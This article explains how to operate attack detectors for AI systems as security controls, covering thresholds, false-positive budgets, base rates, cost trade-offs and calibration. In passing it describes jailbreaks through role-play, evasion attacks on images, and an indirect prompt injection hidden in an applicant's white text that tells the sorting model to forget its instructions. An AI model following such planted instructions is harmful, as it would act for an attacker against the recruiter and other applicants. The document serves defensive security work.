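# Running adversarial-attack detectors as security controls: thresholds, repeat testing and incident handling

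## What does an attack detector do, and what makes it a security control?

An adversarial-attack detector is a program or model that scores each input to an AI system for how likely it is to be an attack. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the detector flags the input. The organisation running the system decides whether to block a flagged input, send it to a person, or only log it. Researchers built such detectors for image classifiers in the 2010s, and companies now use them to screen inputs to chatbots and other assistants that run on large language models.

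In an evasion attack, someone alters the data a model receives, for example by making small changes to a traffic sign so that the vision model in a self-driving car mistakes it for another sign. A jailbreak uses instructions. For example, a user tells a chatbot to play an expert bound by no rules, then asks the expert for something that the chatbot's safety training would normally lead it to refuse. Instructions can also arrive inside a document, which is usually called indirect prompt injection. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats*, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and controls against them, gives the example of a job applicant who adds a line in white text on a white page, telling the reader to forget its instructions and invite this person. The recruiter can't see the line, but the language model that sorts the applications receives it with the rest of the text and may act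 on it.

### How a detector arrives at a score

The simplest detectors run a statistical test on the input. For text, a common choice is perplexity, which rises as a language model gets worse at predicting the next word. Some automated jailbreaks append a string of near-random characters to a request, which raises the perplexity. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used perplexity as a baseline for comparison with more elaborate detectors. They also point out that such surface cues are unreliable because many jailbreaks change the wording and structure of a request while keeping its harmful intent.

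Another approach compares the model's answer to the original input with its answer to a simplified copy. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) simplified images by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels together. An unaltered picture of a stop sign still looks like a stop sign afterwards, but a carefully tuned alteration tends to lose its effect. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, from 0 (identical answers) to 2 (complete disagreement). Suppose a model gives an altered sign probabilities of 0.95 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "stop", and gives the smoothed copy 0.10 and 0.90. The score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70.

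Whether a score of 1.70 is high depends on the images. Xu and colleagues set thresholds that no more than 5% of legitimate images exceeded. For their best detectors, the thresholds were 0.0029 on handwritten digits and 1.2128 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so a score of 0.5 would count as an attack on the digits but as normal on ImageNet. The detectors caught about 98% of successful attacks on the digits and about 85% on two collections of photographs, but those attacks were designed without considering the detector. An adaptive attack, which is designed with the detector in mind and revised according to its responses, is a much harder test.

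Text classifiers learn from labelled examples of attacks and harmless inputs, and most produce a score between 0 and 1. Some weigh individual words, while others are small language models fine-tuned for the task. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the classifier either blocks each input or forwards it unchanged. The classifier keeps no memory of earlier requests and never receives the main model's reply.

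These classifiers struggle with hard benign inputs, which are harmless texts that resemble attacks, such as questions about prompt injection or instruction manuals. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared several off-the-shelf classifiers on the kind of material that assistants retrieve to answer questions. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of the malicious inputs but also flagged 69% of the benign ones, because how-to text is full of commands and a classifier that receives only the text cannot tell an ordinary command from a planted one. A classifier from the company ProtectAI caught 88.8% of the malicious inputs and flagged only 7.0% of the benign ones. The paper used the comparison to promote a detector that also reads the user's question, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the gap between 7% and 69% is too wide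 for that to explain. For high-risk uses, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends a large language model as the judge, although this adds delay and computing cost, and crafted inputs may influence the judge as well.

A classifier can also use the main model's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. They ran the prompts through a chat model, recorded the activations, and fitted a logistic regression, which separates the two groups using a weighted sum of the activations. They chose the layer that gave the best separation in cross-validation. The same weighted sum then scores new prompts. The hope is that the activations still contain evidence of harmful intent even when the attacker has reworded the prompt.

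Such a detector needs access to the model's internals, which an organisation renting a model over the internet often lacks. It also depends so heavily on its reference prompts that two copies of the same software with different prompts are effectively different detectors. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed the reference prompts in some of these detectors, the share of attacks caught changed substantially for particular attack families (groups of attacks that work in the same way). Better coverage of one family could mean worse coverage of another.

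The remaining kind of detector examines a series of inputs from one user. An attacker who has no access to a model's internals often has to try many slight variations of an image and watch how the answers change. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing each user's queries for a limited period and measuring how far each new query lies from its nearest neighbours among them. An unusually small average distance suggests that such a search is under way, so the operator has to reverse the sign if a high score is to mean danger. The paper set the threshold at the distance that would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order.

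Legitimate images may also set off a detector that looks for similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a CCTV camera, which closely resemble one another. The paper also describes a variant that ignores similarity and flags accounts with many queries on which the model's top two answers are almost equally probable, since an attacker close to success tends to work near the boundary between two answers. Neither version helps much against someone who spreads queries over many accounts, or who prepares the attack on a similar model elsewhere and submits it once.

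### From scores to rates

In an invented example, a detector has scored 1,000 inputs, and people have since identified the 20 that were attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign inputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Papers usually call it the true-positive rate or recall. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flags are therefore false alarms, even though the detector wrongly flags only one benign input in twenty.

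Precision changes with the base rate. If the same detector met two attacks in 1,000 inputs instead of twenty, it would on average catch 1.8 of them and flag 49.9 benign inputs, and precision would drop to 3.5%. The detection rate and the false-positive rate would not change, because each is calculated from only one row of the table. The operating point is the pair of these rates at a given threshold. A higher threshold might flag 12 of the 20 attacks and 10 of the 980 benign inputs, giving a different operating point with 60% detection and a false-positive rate of about 1%. Precision would then be 55%. Which operating point is better depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms cause.

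Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. The detector in the table classifies 949 of every 1,000 inputs correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly. Xu and colleagues chose not to set their thresholds by accuracy for a similar reason: most real traffic is benign, so a detector with high accuracy can still produce too many false alarms to be useful.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the figure papers quote most readily. It measures how well the scores rank attacks above benign inputs across all thresholds. It equals the fraction of all possible pairs of one attack and one benign input in which the attack has the higher score, with ties counting as half. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs, so a count of 18,620 gives an AUROC of 0.95. Random scores give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

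A detector with a high AUROC can still catch few attacks at a particular threshold. If every attack in a family scores higher than 94% of benign inputs and lower than the other 6%, the AUROC for that family is 0.94. But a threshold that flags only the top 5% of benign inputs is higher than all of these attacks' scores, so the detector catches none of them. Tehabsim and colleagues measured similar cases, with high AUROC but low detection for particular families, and recommend AUROC only as a complement to the rates at a stated threshold.

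### The OWASP AI Exchange's controls

In security, a control is a measure that an organisation maintains to reduce a particular risk. The OWASP AI Exchange, a project of the software-security organisation OWASP, provides the fullest public descriptions of controls built around attack detectors. According to its *AI Security Overview*, the project has contributed 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft European standard intended to support the EU's AI Act, and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. Four of the Exchange's controls cover the detection of hostile inputs.

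| Control | What it examines | A limitation that the catalogue states |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous input handling | Whether an input differs markedly from the training data, with no prior idea of what an attack looks like | Many evasion attacks resemble normal input |
| Evasion input handling | Signs of manipulation within a single input | Attackers may craft inputs that defeat both the model and the detector |
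| Prompt injection I/O handling | Manipulative instructions in text, images or files, and unwanted output | No method finds every manipulative instruction, and accuracy differs between languages |
| Unwanted input series handling | Patterns across many inputs from one actor or source | Legitimate testers can look like attackers, and attackers can use several identities |

A fifth control, on monitoring use, collects the signals from these four and connects them to logging and response. The catalogue records what its contributors consider good practice but does not include measured detection rates for the four controls in the table.

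The OWASP AI Exchange's warning about anomalies matters most to an operator choosing among detectors: "Not all anomalous input is malicious, and not all malicious input is anomalous." It gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a horse after being trained on vehicles, pedestrians, cats and dogs. The horse is far outside the training data but is not an attack. The altered traffic sign is malicious but may not register as anomalous, because the attacker tried to keep it looking normal. An operator who relies on anomaly scores alone will be alerted to the horse but may miss the sign. Anomaly detection is still useful for attacks that do stand out, such as visible patches stuck onto an object.

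### What makes a detector a control

The organisation's list of controls might describe the detector for the recruiter's assistant as follows. The head of application security owns the detector. Its objective is to keep instructions hidden in uploaded applications from reaching the model that sorts the applications. At its chosen threshold, it flagged 1% of 3,000 genuine past applications and caught 170 of 200 planted instructions in a test on 14 September. A flagged application goes to a human recruiter, so that no honest applicant loses an interview because of a false alarm. The system logs the score, the detector version and the recruiter's decision.

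That entry names an owner, an objective, an operating point, dated test evidence, a response and a record. Without them, the organisation has only a program that outputs numbers. Treating exactly these six as the minimum is a judgement, but each has support in the guidance or the measurements.

Ownership of a detector can easily become unclear because the work is split between two professions. The OWASP AI Exchange classes its four detection controls as work for AI engineers and the monitoring of use as work for information security, so each team can easily assume that the other is looking after the threshold. Under the Exchange's *General controls*, the organisation's security programme should take responsibility for threats specific to AI. Assigning that responsibility to a named person makes it workable.

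An organisation has to state in its objective what the detector is for, because a detection rate may mean less than it seems to. Tehabsim and colleagues interpret their rate as the share of attack prompts recognised, not as harm prevented, because a manual audit showed that the labels in two collections of harmful requests did not reliably indicate harm that someone could act on. Shire and Kim likewise count an attack as successful once it gets past the classifier, regardless of how the main model responds. Such figures cannot show that an organisation has met an objective of "no harmful answers".

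The OWASP AI Exchange advises testing the detector on normal use and setting the threshold where the false-positive rate is still acceptable. The operator therefore needs a false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate it has decided to accept, and a calibration set, the benign inputs whose scores fix the threshold. Many detectors come with a default threshold instead. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, took 0.5 as the default for each. It also reported detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, but found that threshold on the same benign inputs that it used for the evaluation. A real deployment has to choose its threshold before the traffic arrives, so this method favours the detectors, as the paper acknowledges.

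Test evidence needs a date and a version number because both the attacks and the detector change. Revalidation means repeating the tests that justified relying on the detector, using new attacks and new benign traffic. A detection event is a single flagged input that no one has judged yet. An alert is one or more detection events sent to a person or system for a decision. An incident is an event judged to have harmed, or to threaten, the system, its data or its users. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests documenting a response to each detection that a system uses. An audit trail, protected against alteration, should let a later reader reconstruct what the detector found and what people decided and did.

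### Who provides the detector and who operates it

Often one company, the provider, builds a detector and another organisation, the operator, relies on it. The provider trains the detector, sets any default threshold and publishes test results. The operator runs the detector on its own traffic and bears the consequences of any errors. Problems arise when each assumes the other is responsible for the threshold.

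The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry body Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes that every activity have exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, a prompt injection gets past the guardrails of a customer-service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' processes from each other, and the application developer for guardrails, input validation and limits on data access. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot may reach, and maintaining incident procedures.

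The CoSAI framework has no separate role for the maker of a detector. But a detector is often itself a model, so the duties CoSAI gives to model providers fit reasonably well. Those duties are to document benchmarks and intended use, and to give notice of new versions and vulnerabilities. Responsibility for the threshold is harder to assign, because the framework makes the developer responsible for implementing guardrails but leaves acceptable levels of risk to those who govern the system. The sensible reading is that the deploying organisation decides how many false alarms it will tolerate, and the developer configures the detector to stay within that limit and shows that it does.

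The provider's own test results cannot settle that last point. Shire and Kim note that the makers of two widely available prompt-injection classifiers report results on private test sets that outsiders cannot verify. Even honest, public results would describe only the provider's test inputs, and the operator's users may write quite differently. The OWASP AI Exchange repeatedly advises providers to say clearly when a control is more practical for the deployer than for them, and for rate limits it calls for documenting the delegation. For a detector, the document would have to state at least who sets the threshold, who tests it on live traffic, and how much notice the operator gets before the provider changes the model behind the score.

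## How does an operator's tolerance become a threshold?

Few organisations state their tolerance for errors as a detector score. A product manager might accept disrupting one harmless request in a thousand. A security team might have time to read 200 alerts a day, and a finance department might have an estimate of what a successful attack would cost. An operator can derive a threshold from any of these, but the resulting thresholds can differ widely, even for the same detector on the same traffic.

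Take an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its base rate is 0.01%. The operator is considering three thresholds, which on an average day would give these results:

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | about 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | about 1,000 | 70 | 30 | 6.5% |
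| 0.01% | 50% | about 100 | 50 | 50 | 33% |

The detection rates are invented too, but the pattern holds for any detector, because raising a threshold can never increase either rate.

### A false-positive budget

The simplest method starts from a false-positive budget. The operator scores a calibration set of benign inputs and sorts the scores from highest to lowest. With 10,000 scores and a budget of 1%, at most 100 benign inputs may be flagged, so the threshold goes just above the 101st highest score. Tehabsim and colleagues define their thresholds in essentially this way, as the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores for a budget α, which for 1% is the 99th percentile. If 300 benign inputs tie for the highest score, the operator has to set the threshold above all of them or go over budget. A budget of 0.01% allows only one false flag in 10,000 benign inputs, so a tight budget needs much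 more benign data than a loose one.

This method is practical because it needs no attack examples, and most organisations have plenty of benign traffic but few confirmed attacks. However, the operator can't determine the detection rate from the budget alone and has to measure it in a separate test, with attacks, at the chosen threshold.

Research papers offer only rough guidance on the size of the false-alarm budget. Tehabsim and colleagues used 5% to allow comparison with earlier work, and 1% as a stricter setting closer to real deployment. In the invented service, even 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day. It may help to express the budget as how often one user would be falsely flagged, which a product team can judge without knowing anything about detectors. For someone who sends 20 requests a day, that would be about every five days at 1%, every 50 days at 0.1% and every 500 days at 0.01%.

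### One per cent of what?

Before choosing the number, the operator has to decide what unit it applies to, because a detector may score short pieces of text while its users care about whole documents or finished tasks.

A detector with a low false-positive rate per window can have a very high one per document. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for planted instructions that stay dormant until some later condition is met. It scores overlapping windows of 15 words and gives the document the highest window score, so one false flag is enough to flag the whole document. If each of N windows has a false-positive rate p, and errors in different windows are independent, the rate for the document is 1 − (1 − p)^N. An operator who allows a 1% false-positive rate per window would then flag 98% of benign documents with 402 windows, or about 2,000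 words.

Rearranging the formula gives the rate each window has to meet, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N), where α is now the budget for documents. With a budget of 1% of documents and 402 windows per document, that rate is 0.0025%, or about one window in 40,000.

The formula fits Szczepaniak and colleagues' measurements surprisingly well, even though it assumes that errors in different windows are independent. Each window starts five words after the last, so neighbours share ten of their 15 words and their errors ought to occur together, which would make the formula overestimate false positives. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 30.6% of benign 100-word documents, which contain 18 windows each. That implies a rate of about 2% per window. At that rate, the formula predicts that the detector would flag 86% of benign 500-word documents, which contain 98 windows each, and the measured figure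 was 85.6%. At 2,000 words, the detector flagged every benign document. AUROC stayed above 0.997 at every length, so the detector still ranked attacks above benign documents almost perfectly even when its fixed threshold had become useless.

An operator can avoid the formula by calibrating on complete benign documents. The operator records the highest window score in each document and takes the quantile of those maxima as the threshold. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, did the equivalent for detectors that look for information-gathering spread over many accounts. They recorded the highest score in each of 299 benign traffic streams and used the third highest of those maxima as the threshold, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate. That target applies to one decision per complete stream, for streams of comparable length, and they state that it is not a general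 production rate. Length also matters for documents. When Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on emails and applied it to government reports with a median length of 6,690 words, the detector flagged 83.9% of the benign reports. They recommend thresholds that take length into account.

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email program or a web browser, and an operator may want to screen everything those tools return. If a task involves 20 tool outputs and the detector wrongly flags 1% of benign outputs, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. If every flag stops the task, nearly one in five benign tasks fails. Over a session of ten such tasks, the chance of at least one false flag is 87%. To keep false flags to 1% of tasks, the operator needs a false-flag rate of about 0.05% per output.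 Screening more outputs doesn't increase detection proportionally either, because if only one of the 20 contains the planted instruction, the detector has only one chance to catch it.

Some evaluations of agent monitors already count false positives per run. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false positive if its guardrail intervenes at any step. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action still serves the user's request. One suspicious action is enough to flag the run. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the monitor flagged 17.3% of benign runs with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 3.8% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDrift, a benchmark whose harmless runs included difficult ones, it flagged 22.1%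 with Llama and 31.3% with Claude. An operator can't infer these rates from the error rate for a single step, and should measure them on complete runs.

### Why most alarms are false

At the 1% setting, the invented service has more than 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. The general formula is

precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F),

where b is the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, F has far more influence than D. Suppose the detector caught all 100 attacks at the 1% setting instead of 90. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. If it still caught 90 but had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would rise to 8.3%.

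The argument appeared in computer security well before detectors for AI inputs existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive vastly outnumber the sick. Most people guess much higher. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is when estimating that chance.

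Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000. Even if an intrusion detector recognised all 20 records, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it recognised 70% of them at the same false-positive rate, that share would drop only to 58%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share would be about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness, and he doubted that detectors could reach the rate required. He published a journal version, *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, in 2000.

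Axelsson acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions. His conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures, so long as benign records outnumber intrusions by thousands to one, but it does depend on how the alarms are handled. He had in mind one security officer with other duties, and believed that if most alarms were false, the officer would quickly learn to ignore all of them, even with time to investigate each one. An automatic response avoids this problem, and if it does little harm to honest users, low precision may be acceptable. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposed policies based on waiting times as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

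Recent tests of AI detectors also show that precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, falls as attacks become rarer. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained to recognise hijacked agents had an AUROC of 0.879. At their chosen threshold, it caught 77% of attacked sessions and flagged 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, with about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%. Shire and Kim report that a prompt-injection classifier's precision fell from 89.3% to 7.0% as the number of benign inputs per attack rose from 9 to 999.

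Published precision figures are therefore of little use to operators, who should recalculate precision for their own traffic. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. Precision also depends on the kind of benign input. At the same 2% attack rate, the precision of the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 fell from 11.7% on ordinary harmless sessions to 3.9% when all the harmless sessions were hard benign ones.

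Operators seldom know their own base rate either. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. At the 0.1% setting, the invented service would have a precision of 0.7% with 10 attacks a day and 41% with 1,000. It would have about 1,000 false alarms a day in both cases, so the operator can predict the workload from false alarms much more confidently than the precision.

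### A limit on daily reviews

Suppose the service has two analysts who need five minutes per alert. Each can read about 100 alerts in a working day, so together they can read about 200. The matching threshold is the score that 200 of the 1,000,000 daily requests reach, which is the 99.98th percentile of all traffic. The operator can find this score without labeling any requests.

Of the three settings in the table, only the 0.01% one is within the two analysts' capacity, with 150 alerts a day. The 0.1% setting would need about 11 analysts and the 1% setting about 105. Exceeding capacity can be worse than accepting a lower detection rate. If the two analysts picked 200 alerts at random from the 10,090 at the 1% setting, they would find about two attacks. At the 0.01% setting, they would read every alert and find 50. If they instead worked through the longer list from the highest score down,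 the real threshold would be the score they had reached by the end of the day.

Traffic varies, so a fixed threshold produces more alerts on some days than on others. The operator could instead have analysts review the 200 highest-scoring requests each day. That keeps the workload steady, but the cutoff score then changes daily, and no one can be sure which requests qualify until the day is over. Requests to send money need to be reviewed sooner than that.

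An operator can also stay within the limit by screening fewer requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that restricting checks to high-value decisions can raise the effective base rate. Suppose 50,000 of the service's daily requests can move money or send data out, and 80 of the 100 attacks are among them. Screening only these requests at the 0.1% setting would give about 50 false alarms and catch 56 attacks, provided the detector performs as well on them as on the full traffic. That makes 106 alerts a day, compared with 150 from screening everything at the 0.01% setting, and catches six more attacks. However, the 20 attacks among the other requests would go through unscreened.

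### Expected cost

The third method weighs the two kinds of error in money. Let p be the probability that a request is an attack, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed attack. Flagging the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the flag is a mistake only if the request is benign. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

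p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. In this form it treats correct decisions as free.

Suppose a missed attack costs the service $5,000 on average and a false alarm costs $0.50, perhaps because the service refuses the request and the user has to rephrase it. The cut-off is then 0.50 / 5,000.50, or about 0.01%, which is also the service's base rate of attacks. Without a detector, refusing every request would cost $499,950 a day and refusing none would cost $500,000, so the operator would have little reason to prefer either. With a detector, the operator would flag any request that is more likely than average to be an attack.

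An operator can compare this cut-off with the detector's scores only if the scores are calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, one in five of the inputs scored 0.2 are attacks. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost rule requires this calibration and that many scores only rank the inputs. A score calibrated on a test collection can still be wrong in use, where attacks may be more or less common. Suppose half the collection consisted of attacks, and a request scores 0.99. In the collection, the odds that it is an attack are 99 to 1. In the invented service, benign requests outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1%. A score of 0.5 would correspond to 0.01%.

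A more practical approach is to calculate the total cost at each candidate threshold on labelled data, adjusted to the real base rate, and choose the lowest. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes a version of this under the name "thresholding". For the three settings, the daily totals are:

| Cost of a missed attack | 1% setting | 0.1% setting | 0.01% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
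| $5,000 | $55,000 | $150,500 | $250,050 |
| $200 | $7,000 | $6,500 | $10,050 |
| $20 | $5,200 | $1,100 | $1,050 |

At $5,000 per miss, the loosest setting is by far the cheapest, even though 99% of its alarms are false. Moving from the 0.1% setting to the 1% setting adds about 9,000 false alarms, which cost $4,500, and catches 20 more attacks, so it saves money if a miss costs more than $225. By the same reasoning, the 0.01% setting is the cheapest of the three if a miss costs less than $22.50. The cheapest setting depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm, and it changes at ratios of 45 and 450.

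Cost therefore favours the 1% setting, but the analysts have capacity only for the 0.01% setting. The conflict remains even when the analysts' time is included in the cost. If every false alarm took a five-minute review at $60 an hour, or $5, the 1% setting would still be the cheapest, at $100,000 a day against $155,000 and $250,500 for the other two settings. On these figures the organisation should hire about a hundred more analysts. Few organisations would, and they would have some reason to hesitate, because the recommendation depends entirely on the $5,000 figure. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) builds the resource limit into a cost-based threshold, which at least gives the best result for the staff available.

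The cost of a miss is the least certain number in the calculation. An operator can time its analysts and count the users who give up after a refusal, but it doesn't see most of the attacks it misses. Many of those attacks fail. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) ran prompt injections against two small language models with no other defence, and 41% succeeded on one model and 43% on the other. If a successful attack costs the operator $5,000, a miss costs about $2,050 on average at the 41% rate. The paper found no sign that missed attacks are weaker than caught ones. For two production detectors, the missed attacks succeeded 39% to 44% of the time and the caught ones 37% to 46%.

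The damage from a successful attack depends on what the system can reach, and a few very large losses may make up most of the average. If one miss in 10,000 leads to a $50 million loss and the rest are harmless, the average cost of a miss is $5,000. If it's one in 250,000, the average is $200, and the 0.1% setting becomes the cheapest. At ten misses a day, even the higher frequency means one such loss in about 1,000 days, so a first year without one would be unsurprising in either case. The operator will probably get further by asking whether the average miss costs more than $225 than by estimating the exact cost.

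*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each record can have its own threshold if misclassification costs differ between records. A request that could trigger a bank transfer would then need less evidence to be flagged than one that could only produce text.

### Several thresholds on one score

Operators don't have to treat every flagged request the same way. A common arrangement sets three thresholds on one score. The system logs requests above the lowest, sends an alert for those above the middle one, and blocks those above the highest. The OWASP AI Exchange says that the response typically depends on confidence, the type of threat and the potential impact, and that logging alone may be enough when confidence is low or the impact negligible.

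If the invented service used its three settings in this way, its traffic would divide as follows:

| Response | Benign requests | Attacks | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | about 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Alert | about 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Log only | about 9,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| None | about 989,900 | 10 | 0.001% |

The analysts would find an attack in about one alert in 46, or 2.2%. That is much lower than the 6.5% precision of the 0.1% setting, because the system has already blocked the most obvious attacks. The 920 alerts are also far more than two people can read, so the operator would have to raise the alert threshold or filter the alerts with a second detector first.

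Logging may help an investigator later, but the 20 attacks that the system only logs would still reach the model, at an expected cost of $100,000 a day if a miss really costs $5,000. A mild automatic response would suit this group better. The OWASP AI Exchange mentions removing suspect content from the input and switching to a mode with reduced functionality. A milder response disrupts honest users less, which lowers C_false and the probability needed to justify acting. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of calling someone back before a high-value transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls.

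Operators usually send requests with middling scores to human reviewers and block those with the highest scores. This order assumes that a wrongful block does more harm than an unnecessary review. In the invented service, a wrongful block costs $0.50 and a review costs $5, so on cost alone the operator should start blocking requests at a lower score than it starts reviewing them. The usual order makes more sense in a service where a block could delay a payment or a medical answer.

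### ConformalGuard

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) describe a way to attach a false-positive limit to each response. They tested it on emails, with phishing and spam as the attacks. The operator freezes the detector and scores a calibration set, here 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. For each new email, the system counts how many of the 2,000 scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by 2,001 to get a conformal p-value. If nine scored at least as high, the p-value is 10/2,001, or just under 0.005.

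The system clears an email automatically if its p-value is above 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.01 an analyst reviews it, and between 0.01 and 0.005 a specialist does. At 0.005 or below, the system blocks the email, but staff can undo the block. The p-value shows how unusual the score would be for a legitimate email, not the probability that the email is legitimate.

The limits follow from how a new email's score ranks against the calibration scores. If a new legitimate email resembles another random draw from the calibration pool, its score is equally likely to take any place among the 2,001. Its chance of landing in the top 0.5% is therefore at most 0.5%, and ties can only lower it. The same reasoning applies to each threshold, so at most 10% of legitimate emails should reach an analyst or a stricter response, at most 1% a specialist or a block, and at most 0.5% a block. Formally, this requires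 exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration emails and the new one would make no statistical difference.

Bista and colleagues compared this with the usual practice of choosing a threshold on a separate validation set. They used a fine-tuned BERT (a small language model) and two older general-purpose models prompted to estimate the probability of phishing. They targeted a false-positive rate of 1%.

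| Detector | False-positive rate, ordinary threshold | False-positive rate, ConformalGuard | Detection rate, ordinary threshold | Detection rate, ConformalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

ConformalGuard met the target each time, but with GPT-4o it lost more than a third of the detections because the scores were too coarse. GPT-4o gave only ten different values across the whole collection and Claude Sonnet 4 gave eleven, so many emails shared a score and the threshold could only move past them all at once. BERT gave 1,176 different values and lost almost no detections. Two standard methods of recalibrating scores made no difference for the two prompted models, because neither method can separate tied emails. Averaging three randomly varied answers from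 GPT-4o raised detection to 73.2% at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Random tie-breaking gave 80.0% detection, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random number, which makes it harder to explain later why the system blocked an email.

ConformalGuard reduced workload modestly for BERT, the detector that already worked well. In a simulated inbox with 2% malicious email, it cut BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, a reduction of 25 (95% confidence interval 10 to 43). The benefit of the method is that it finds the threshold beforehand, using only legitimate emails. Bista and colleagues state that it doesn't improve the ranking of emails. Someone who already knew the labels of the test emails could have chosen the same threshold by hand.

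The guarantee covers only false positives. It does not ensure a minimum detection rate, resistance to adaptive attacks or equal treatment of different groups of users. It also fails if legitimate traffic changes. When BERT was calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on legitimate emails from another, the false-positive rate was 2.1%, against a target of 1%. The calibration set may also be unrepresentative from the start, because the emails that staff have confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample of all legitimate emails.

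An operator screening prompts would have to retest the method and choose its own cut-offs. In the hypothetical service, the paper's cut-off of 0.10 for analyst review could send up to 100,000 benign requests a day to a team that can read 200.

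## Will the threshold behave the same on real traffic?

An operator who sets a threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% may find that the rate is 2% or 20% once the detector is running. The calibration set may have been too small to place the threshold accurately. The larger errors in published tests occur because real users write differently from the people who wrote the calibration inputs, and collecting more of the same inputs can't correct that.

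### How many benign inputs are enough?

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the size of a benign sample. To measure a false-positive rate p with a relative error of at most r, an operator needs about

n = 4 / (r²p)

benign inputs. For a rate of 0.1% and an error of 25%, that is 4 / (0.0625 × 0.001) = 64,000. The true rate then lies roughly between 0.075% and 0.125%. In the invented service with its million requests a day, the 0.1% setting could therefore mean anything from 750 to 1,250 false alarms.

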